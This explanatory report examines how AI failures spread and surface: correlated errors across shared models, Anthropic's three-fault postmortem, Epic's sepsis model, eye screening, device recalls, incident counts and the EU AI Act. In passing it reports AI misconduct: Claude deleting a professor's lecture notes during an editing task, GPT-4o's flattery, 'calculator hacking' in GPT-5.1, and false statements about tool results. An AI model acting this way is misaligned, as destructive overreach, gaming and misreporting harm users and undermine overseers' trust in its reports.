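After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of how failures spread. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* explains that every part of a system can fail, and that occasionally two or more small failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. These interactions are more likely in a system with interactive complexity, where many parts share connections or feed back into one another and operators have only indirect information about them. They do more damage if the system also has tight coupling, meaning that its steps cannot be delayed, reordered or easily replaced, because a failure can then spread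 before anyone understands it. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

Complexity and tight coupling don't always occur together. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so people understand why it is failing even if they can't stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can take over a class. Perrow rated nuclear plants high on both. Three Mile Island had four failures, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them by itself. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half the reactor core melted.

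The insurer's chatbot is loosely coupled to the pharmacy while it only answers questions, because a customer can check with a pharmacist before taking anything. The coupling tightens if the chatbot can place orders that the pharmacy ships within the hour.

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more optimistic. They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which had long safety records despite obvious hazards, and called them high-reliability organisations. They attributed the records to expertise, constant attention to small problems and a willingness to learn from them.

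*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticises both normal accident theory and high reliability theory. Perrow rated aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet commercial flights rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining, which he rated much lower, has historically been very dangerous. The designers of air traffic control deliberately made it loosely coupled by dividing the airspace into sectors, limiting the contact between them, and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. It is therefore not evidence that a good organisation can safely run a tightly coupled system.

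If Leveson and colleagues are right, designers can choose how tightly to couple a system, though loose coupling usually makes a system somewhat less efficient. Perrow came to think the world was less tightly coupled than many people had feared. Many computers failed when the year 2000 arrived, but the failures stayed isolated. He also classed Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the Challenger space shuttle as avoidable mistakes, not normal accidents.

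### How much of this applies to AI?

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, by Noam Kolt, Michal Shur-Ofry and Reuven Cohen, argues that AI systems, together with their development and surroundings, are complex systems in a stronger sense than Simon's. It lists five properties, and the evidence for them varies widely.

| Property | Basis for applying it to AI |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear growth | Measured: the computing power used to train models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024 |
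| Unpredictable scaling and emergence | Partly measured: loss follows regular curves, but the comparison of new abilities to water freezing is an analogy |
| Feedback loops | Documented for some uses, such as house-price forecasts that influence house prices |
| Cascading effects | Mostly an analogy with power and communication networks, where one outage can cause another |
| Tail risks (rare but very severe harms) | Hypothetical cases, such as AI controlling the water supply that cools the data centres it runs on |

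Exponential growth in computing power is the best-measured of the five properties, but it supports the argument least. It happened because companies chose to buy more computing power, which is little evidence of how failures spread. Cascades matter most here, but Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen say only that they "could—and perhaps already do—arise" in AI. Simon began his own article by warning that "Metaphor and analogy can be helpful, or they can be misleading". *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that he never adopted the theory of complex adaptive systems, which Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen rely on. A system can therefore fit Simon's definition without having all five properties.

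The paper also claims that applications built on the same model may fail together instead of independently, and this claim is easier to test.

### Ten firms and one model

Suppose ten insurers each face a 1% chance this year that their chatbot will start giving a certain kind of dangerous advice. They could use ten separate models that fail independently, or share one model whose fault affects them all.

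| | Ten separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of insurers affected | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one is affected | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten are affected | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 100 |

Sharing a model doesn't change the expected number of failures, and it makes a year without any failure more likely. The danger is that ten simultaneous failures may be much worse than ten separate ones. If one chatbot fails, pharmacists can handle the extra calls, but they may not cope if all ten fail in the same week. If the harm grows with the square of the number of insurers affected, the expected harm is about nine times as high with the shared model.

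Real cases fall between these extremes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises the theory that institutions using the same model make perfectly correlated errors. Perfect correlation is an upper limit, because the institutions give the model different instructions and ask it different questions. Separate models are not fully independent either. If a tenth of each insurer's 1% risk comes from a common cause, such as a misleading medical website that every developer used for training, the chance that all ten insurers fail together is about 1 in 1,000.

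Firms may have little reason to avoid relying on the same scoring system. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that sharing one can look like the best choice to each firm and still leave society worse off than independent, less precise judgements would.

### Do rival models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. In another set of 349 models, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

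Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An insurer would have gained almost nothing by using one as a backup for the other.

The comparison with random choice may exaggerate the problem, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If one of the three wrong answers accounts for 75% of all mistakes and the other two for 12.5% each, two models that err independently will agree 59% of the time when both are wrong (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²). This is almost exactly what Kim and colleagues found. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the same data with a statistical model that allows for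 the difficulty of each question and answer. The excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

However, this correction can hide real similarity. The statistical model estimates how hard each question is from the mistakes of the models being compared, so if those models all share a weakness, the questions it affects look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the similarity between them seemed to disappear, and it reappeared as they added models from other companies. They could not tell whether the correction had hidden real similarity among the 71 models.

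The insurers' customers get the same bad advice whichever explanation is right, but the remedy depends on the cause. Using a different supplier helps if the errors come from shared training, but not if the question causes errors in every model.

Software engineers have long tried to guard against failures by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written by people working separately failed on the same inputs much more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents and a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts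 of the instructions. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible groups of three had none.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller gains from tests of twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, the share was below 30%. Using different models therefore helps, but it won't bring the chance of a joint failure anywhere near 1 in 10²⁰.

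### Three faults in one service

Even one company's service has many connected parts. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and offers it directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults made Claude's answers worse, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains.

The first fault began on 5 August, when the system started sending some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first, 0.8% of the model's requests went to the wrong servers. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how the system spread work between servers, which accidentally increased that share. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others. About 30% of people using Claude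 Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

A configuration error on 25 August caused the second fault. Servers using Google's chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some got code with obvious errors.

The third fault appeared when engineers removed a workaround that Anthropic had used since December 2024 for a bug that sometimes discarded the most probable next token. In August the engineers fixed what they believed was the cause, but removing the workaround exposed a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Whether the deeper bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed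 that it affected one model and suspected that it affected two others. The company reported the share of requests affected for the first fault only.

Anthropic normally runs standard tests and tries changes on a small group of users before releasing them widely. The tests did not pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the complaints seemed to have no single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

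The third fault is close to what Perrow described, because a sensible repair interacted with a hidden defect in a way nobody expected. But the coupling was fairly loose, because most users could notice a strange answer and ask again, and engineers could undo the changes. Keeping the same version of the model would not have protected the insurer, since the faults were in the software around the model.

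### Who knows what

These faults were hard to find partly because no one had all the relevant information. Anthropic's engineers knew about the servers but could see few of the bad answers that users received, and they needed help from the team that maintained the compiler.

A longer supply chain divides knowledge further. The model's developer knows how it trained the model and what it tested, but may not know that an insurer's customers are asking about medicines. The firm that builds the application knows which documents and tools it connected, but not what changed in the latest version of the model. The customer knows which tablets she takes and whether she followed the advice, but probably not that a language model wrote it. If she falls ill, each of them has part of the explanation but no obvious reason to suspect the other parts.

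Older industries have had the same trouble. Encyclopedia.com's *Normal Accidents* retells one of Perrow's cases, in which an oil rig, a mine and a Louisiana lake were connected in ways the operators did not understand, and the lake drained within seven hours. Nobody died. Texaco and the mining company Diamond Crystal then blamed each other. The case illustrates how responsibility can be divided when each company knows only part of the system, but neither it nor Anthropic's account shows how often AI supply chains fail in this way.

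### Agents that agree too much

Companies increasingly have agents work together, or have one model check another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) lists ways this can go wrong: similar agents may react to the same news at the same moment, pass an error along, or fail to notice each other's mistakes.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model traded in a prediction market on the answers to fifty questions. The market got 67.6% right, give or take about 5 points, which was no better than the 70.2% a single agent got alone.

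The usual formula for the number of independent forecasters that N correlated ones are worth is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The average correlation between copies of the same model was about 0.68, which makes ten agents worth about 1.4 independent ones. However many agents join, the value can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.5. These were small markets using a few open-weight model families, so the exact figures may not apply to stronger models.

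Using one model to check another can fail in a similar way. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another's answers, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. If the insurer has a second model approve the chatbot's medical advice, that model may reject few answers only because it makes the same mistakes as the chatbot.

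### The case for sharing one model

A shared model is easier to regulate and repair, and its users can pool their testing. If each of the ten insurers can afford 10,000 tests, together they can afford 100,000. If the model passed every test, the upper limit on its failure rate, by the rule of three, would fall from 0.03% to 0.003%, provided that the insurers' customers ask similar questions.

Suppose the extra testing reduces the yearly risk of dangerous advice from 1% to 0.1%. The chance that all ten insurers fail together is then 1 in 1,000, the same as with ten separate models that had a tenth of their risk in common. But the expected number of failures per year is 0.01, a tenth of the number with separate models. If rival models already share many errors, a single, better-tested model can be the safer choice. It loses this advantage if every insurer assumes that somebody else is doing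 the testing.

Kim and colleagues found both harms and benefits when they simulated firms using models to hire. In the first simulation, each firm used a model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. When twenty firms used randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if each firm had picked interviewees independently at random. If all the firms had shared one model, 75% would have got no interview, because every firm would have interviewed the same people. In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person, so firms had to look further down their lists. When all the firms shared a model, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better, and people who could send only a few applications were at less of a disadvantage. Firms hired the best people when they used the latest models, whose greater accuracy outweighed their shared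 errors.

A fix can also take time to reach every platform. Anthropic released its correction for the misrouted requests on 4 September but did not finish rolling it out to its own service and Google's platform until 16 September. The rollout to Amazon's platform was still incomplete when Anthropic published its account. A harmful change can spread through the same channels, as the routine change of 29 August did.

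The insurer can't control most of this, but it can decide how tightly to connect the model to the pharmacy. For example, it could have a pharmacist approve each order before it goes out, whichever model suggested it, though this would slow deliveries.

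## Which failures came to light only after deployment, and how common are they?

Anthropic could work out what share of requests had gone to the wrong servers because its own systems had routed them. Failure rates for deployed AI are rarely so easy to find. Measuring them requires comparing what a system did with what it should have done, and often nobody records the right answer. Hospitals usually learn eventually which patients had a disease, so much of the best evidence comes from medical systems that each do one job.

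### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the hospital software company Epic Systems released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every fifteen minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

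The Michigan team's main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63.

The model raised an alert in 18% of the hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with about 5% of those it didn't flag. Doctors had often already acted, and the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one in 38 of all the patients it flagged.

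Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from billing records, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Under that definition, a model counts as correct when it flags a patient whose doctor already suspects sepsis. When the Michigan team excluded scores that came after a clinician had stepped in, much of the apparent accuracy disappeared. Singh says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. However, Epic's figure did not measure whether the tool could warn hospitals before their doctors noticed, which is what hospitals wanted.

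Some of Epic's models did better. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of the sepsis model and a model that predicts unplanned readmissions. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's replacement for the sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems.

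| Epic model | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 (pooled) |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 (pooled) |
| Sepsis, version 2 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 |

The first sepsis model's results varied widely around the pooled figure. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests, so the model did worse than chance in at least one. It did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and sicker patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

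Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model performed about as well as Epic had said, but it still raises many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set it to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan test, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1.

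### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy often gave no answer. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and a specialist's reading of a photograph could take ten weeks. Google's model could give a result in under ten minutes and was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used the system in eleven Thai clinics.

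The designers had set the model to reject poor photographs to avoid unreliable guesses. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the model rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected photographs had to visit a specialist on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections added to the delays, and one nurse described screening only ten patients in two hours. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that the researchers then changed the procedure so that specialists reviewed rejected photographs before anyone had to travel.

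The system's medical judgements were good. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial with 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites, in which the system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for specialists who checked the same images.

The system has since screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. A team that included Google staff checked a random sample of 4,537 photographs (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025, *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*). Among the photographs the model accepted, it correctly identified 97.0% of the severe cases. It graded the rest as moderate, which also led to a referral, so every severe case in the sample was referred. The sample contained only 146 severe cases, so by the rule of three the true share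 of severe cases that go unreferred could still be as high as 2%, or about 450 of the estimated 22,200 people with severe disease among those screened.

Although the model was better at judging disease, it still rejected 20.9% of the photographs, a problem nurses had noticed years earlier. The specialists judged 13.1% unusable. Among patients over 60, the model rejected about a third of the photographs.

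Other developers' products are much less consistent. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compared several in India and found that they detected between 59.7% and 97.7% of diseased cases.

### Border checks, lost notes and rehired staff

Recent reports from outside medicine are less exact. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a database of news stories collected and summarised by software, has a November 2026 entry on the Entry/Exit System, which checks travellers' biometric data at Europe's borders. The EU agency eu-LISA sued IBM, Atos and Leonardo after repeated delays and technical failures, and the entry links the faults to long airport queues. Because the entry doesn't distinguish errors in recognising people from ordinary computer trouble, the lawsuit is weak evidence that machine learning was the cause, though it is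 good evidence that the project went badly.

In another entry, Claude was doing a routine editing task when it deleted a year's lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. The files were recoverable, so the harm was small, but a model can cause this kind of harm only if it has access to someone's files.

The OECD monitor also includes a survey by SHL, a firm that sells recruitment tests. It found that employers had asked 19.1% of US workers replaced by AI to come back after the AI failed to perform as expected. This suggests that many employers misjudged what their systems could do, though the survey measured how many workers were asked back rather than how often the systems made errors.

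### Recalls of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised and a database of recalls, so researchers can calculate the share of these devices that have been recalled. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the two in November 2024 and found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 devices, or 6.3%. Many of these devices had several recalls, bringing the total to 182, and 109 of those concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement.

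About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. That route, 510(k), does not require a new trial on people. Only 3.4% of the devices had a recall within a year of clearance, and 8.2% had one within five years.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for manufacturer type, medical specialty and clearance period. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. But these companies may sell more devices, and a fault in a widely used device has more chances to be noticed. The analysis did not adjust for how much people used each device.

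The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the figures. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate, somewhat lower count, with recalls for 43 of 903 devices, or 4.8%. Half of these recalls came within 458 days of authorisation.

Ren and colleagues also found that 2.6% of devices with a clinical study were recalled, compared with 7.8% of devices without one. The gap shrank when they accounted for other device features. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without, though both estimates were very uncertain. Part of the original gap may therefore reflect which kinds of device get clinical studies.

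The most common problem reported for the 43 recalled devices was that people had not used them as the manufacturer expected, which happened with 12 of them. An accuracy test on stored images would not reveal this problem, but watching a few clinics use the device might.

### New drugs also surprise people

Regulators often discover a product's harms late, even after extensive trials. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed the 222 novel drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. According to Pharmacy Times, there were three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and 59 safety communications over an average of 11.7 years. The new risks emerged, on average, about four years after approval.

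Some side effects come to light only after a drug is approved because, according to The Hospitalist, most of the main trials behind an approval have fewer than 1,000 patients and last six months or less. If none of 1,000 patients has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, by the rule of three. At that rate, 3,000 of every million people who take the drug would have the side effect. A short trial also can't reveal harm that takes years to develop.

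The rate depends heavily on what counts as an event. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs, or 69%, had a later safety action, but most of these actions added warnings to the label. Only two drugs left the market for safety reasons. The gap between this 69% and the 6% for AI devices doesn't show that the devices are safer, because a new warning is a much milder step than a recall and regulators may look harder for harm from drugs.

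Even a product with few uses can cause harm that people discover late. A drug has a fixed composition and usually a short list of approved uses, but a small trial followed by very wide use is enough for this to happen. Because the human body is complex, drugs fit the argument about complexity better than the argument about scope.

### Why incident counts are not failure rates

The most widely quoted figures for AI in general are incident counts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024 in the AI Incident Database, whose editors review reports of harm or near harm from deployed systems. The annual count had stayed under 100 until 2022. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 108 new entries from November 2025 to January 2026, and Atherton's later roundup lists 148 from May to July 2026. The OECD monitor, which has a broader scope, recorded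 a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. By November it held about 18,935 incidents and hazards, meaning events that caused harm or might plausibly lead to it.

These counts combine three quantities:

reported incidents = uses × harmful failures per use × share that somebody reports

The AI Incident Database's count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025, but we can't tell from the count alone whether harmful failures became more common per use. Assuming people reported the same share of failures in both years, harmful failures per use fell by about 22% if AI use doubled, but rose by about 29% if it grew by only 20%.

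The share of failures that people report depends partly on the press. Stanford HAI warns that the AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD says incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more attention. That share doesn't measure the failure rate either, because the amount of AI news depends on public interest as well as on how much AI is used.

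Many entries in the OECD monitor aren't failures of an AI system. On 10 November 2026 it listed job cuts at the airline Qantas, a forecast of job losses in Germany and Microsoft's lobbying over data-centre parts. It also listed several frauds, but when a criminal cheats someone with a convincing fake video, the AI has worked as the criminal intended.

Late entries and duplicates also make incident counts harder to interpret. Atherton (2025) notes in *AI Incident Roundup* that some events reach the AI Incident Database long after they happened, so a rise in entries one quarter doesn't necessarily mean that more incidents happened that quarter. The OECD's software will inflate its count whenever it fails to recognise that several articles describe the same event. Counting events also ignores their scale, since Baude's missing notes make one entry, as would an update that made ChatGPT flatter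 hundreds of millions of users.

Most failures never reach a database. At the illustrative volume of a billion messages a day, the rate Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 implies about two million false statements about tool results daily. Most would do little harm, but they would not appear in incident reports. The sepsis model's mistakes were similarly hidden, because a doctor who receives no alert has no reason to report one missing.

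In a survey of business leaders in Stanford HAI's index, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey excluded China and covered only incidents that companies had noticed and were willing to admit.

### Which failures could someone have foreseen?

To judge whether these failures could have been foreseen, it helps to ask whether anyone had warned of the problem and whether an ordinary test would have found it. Each case appears in the first row of the table that fits it.

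| | Cases | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had warned of it | GPT-4o's flattery | OpenAI had discussed the risk, and some testers were uneasy |
| | Grok's praise of Hitler, July 2025 | Tay had shown in 2016 what users could draw out of a lightly filtered chatbot |
| An ordinary test would have found it | Epic's first sepsis model | One hospital found the problem in its own records |
| | Rejected eye photographs | A trial day in a dimly lit clinic would have produced them |
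| Neither | The compiler bug behind some of Claude's errors | It appeared or vanished depending on neighbouring operations |
| | "Calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 | Nobody had imagined it, so nobody had a test |
| | Rare side effects of drugs | Trials were too small or too short |

The chatbot Grok is the least certain of these cases because its developer, xAI, had just relaxed its safety filters, and Stanford HAI reports that critics called the result predictable. It is easier to call a failure predictable afterwards, but Microsoft's experience with Tay was already public. The border system isn't in the table because the reports give too little detail about its faults.

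Even the failures in the last row were not complete surprises. Doctors expect a new drug to have some unknown side effects, and Anthropic already had a workaround for a symptom of the compiler bug. OpenAI's later audit showed that a test could have caught calculator hacking, though nobody had built one yet.

The table can't show what share of all failures people could have foreseen. Failures found by an outside test like Michigan's will always look testable, because such a test can't reveal any other kind. Hindsight also makes warnings seem clearer than they were. Press coverage may instead make failures look less foreseeable than they were, because journalists prefer strange failures to dull ones.

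Still, these cases count against the claim that wider scope usually makes harm unforeseeable. The sepsis model did one task in many hospitals, and its accuracy varied greatly between them. Each hospital could have measured the model's accuracy on its own patients, but every hospital needed to do this, and many did not.

A general-purpose model makes this much worse. Epic's second sepsis model is in use at 95 organisations, so 95 local checks would cover it. If each organisation used a general-purpose model for 100 tasks, the same standard would require 9,500 checks. A competent tester could anticipate most of the failures in any one check, but nobody is likely to pay for them all. On this evidence, wider scope mainly increases the number of foreseeable harms that nobody tests for.

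### Do failures rise with scope or complexity?

None of the studies and databases described here isolates the effect of scope or complexity on failures at a given level of use. To do that, researchers would have to compare systems that differ mainly in scope or complexity, count failures per thousand uses on the same task, and check each system equally carefully.

*The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) argues that a system operating in a wider range of conditions has more points of failure and therefore carries more risk. A cleaning robot, for example, would face weather and uneven ground in a park but not in a flat. The claim is plausible, but the paper supports it with examples rather than failure rates. The robot's owner might also watch it more closely in the park, which could offset some of the added risk.

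The figures most relevant to complexity come from Ren and colleagues, who found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of AI devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices. After adjustment for other features, but not for how often people used the devices, the recall rate for combined devices was still about 4.5 times as high, with a plausible range of 2 to 11 times. Hardware can also overheat or break without parts interacting in unexpected ways.

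By contrast, the more complex version of Epic's sepsis model did better than the simpler one at all four health systems where Wong and colleagues ran both on the same patients. Version 1 was a fairly simple formula that added up weighted inputs, while version 2 combines many decision trees and is harder to follow. But Epic had also addressed problems with the original training method, and each health system had tuned version 2 to its own records, so the improvement doesn't isolate the effect of complexity either.

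## How do laws treat systems with no single purpose and harms nobody foresaw?

The law can deal with such failures in advance, by requiring companies to test what they sell, or afterwards, by making somebody pay for the harm. European product safety law works mainly in advance, which suits products like kettles. The maker states what the kettle is for, tests the design against safety standards, files the results and puts a mark on every kettle it makes. Buyers can rely on the mark because each kettle is practically identical to the one tested, and nearly everyone uses it to boil water.

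A general-purpose model has no narrow purpose, and its developer may replace it within months. The European Union nevertheless based its AI Act, which became law in 2024, on the rules for products.

### Sorting systems by purpose

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as hiring and policing, and placed few or no requirements on most others. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those during three years of negotiations, in which time ChatGPT made it obvious that one model could serve nearly all the listed uses.

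A system's purpose still largely determines whether it is high-risk. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Officials can therefore classify a system before anyone has used it, but the result depends on what the provider writes. For example, the documents for the insurer's chatbot still describe a refund service when customers start asking it about medicines.

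The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers predictable use outside a system's stated purpose and predictable interactions with other systems. A refund chatbot is not high-risk, so its provider doesn't have this duty, even if users can be expected to ask it medical questions.

A customer can also change a system's legal status by changing its purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a company that rents a general-purpose system and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Under Article 25, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, even though it has not altered the model.

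Suppose instead that the company gives all its staff a general assistant, and people in the personnel department use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. They still choose whom to interview, but the summaries may influence them. CERRE finds it unclear whether the company has now become a provider. If so, many ordinary employers would have to meet rules meant for makers of hiring software. If not, a company could avoid the rules by having staff do by hand what a specialised tool would do automatically.

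Agents make this harder. An agent with access to a company's records might start screening applicants as one step in a broader task, even though nobody chose it for that purpose. CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to such cases because it rests on the assumption that a person decided what the system was for.

### When a changed system counts as new

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change that the provider did not foresee or plan for in that assessment is a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider.

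CERRE tries out this definition on a tool whose vendor has assessed it for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs:

| Change | Substantial? |
|---|---|
| The shop also uses the tool for promotions, and adds attendance records and video analysis | Probably |
| The shop uses it for every job it advertises | Unclear, because more people are affected but the tool works as before |
| Staff retrain it regularly on the last twelve months of applications | Unclear, because accuracy may shift between groups of applicants |
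| Staff lower the cut-off for the shortlist, using the vendor's own settings | Unclear, because no code or training data has changed |
| The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool | Depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it |

The wording of the first assessment matters in all these cases. A vendor that planned for a wide range of uses and updates can make many later changes without a new assessment, but it has more to test at the start. A narrower assessment leaves more of the work to the vendor's customers. A general-purpose system usually has no such assessment, so there is nothing to compare the changed system with.

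Even a new assessment may not repeat every test. The Commission's guide to product rules, which CERRE treats as a model for the AI Act, lets a maker skip tests of anything the change did not affect. That makes sense for a kettle with a new handle, but it is riskier for a language model, since fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also changed the advice it gave to people who said they were bored. The provider may need to repeat many of the tests to learn which results the change affected.

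Another gap concerns connected systems. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses a program that scores each patient's risk before surgery, and a separate alarm system uses the scores to decide how closely to monitor patients afterwards. The maker of the scoring program updates it under a plan declared in advance, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose the alarm system closely monitors anyone who scores at least 10%, and a patient who would have scored 12% now scores 8%. The new score is more accurate, but the alarm system will wait longer before it calls a nurse, and nobody has tested it with the new scores. The combined system may have become more dangerous without a substantial modification to any part of it.

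### Approving changes in advance

*Article 43* on the European Commission's website makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn. A change in such a system's performance is not a substantial modification if the provider specified it at the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documents. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must have assessed the change at that time, so the exception doesn't cover whatever the system happens to learn. How the exception fits with the EU's separate law on medical devices is unclear, according to Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*.

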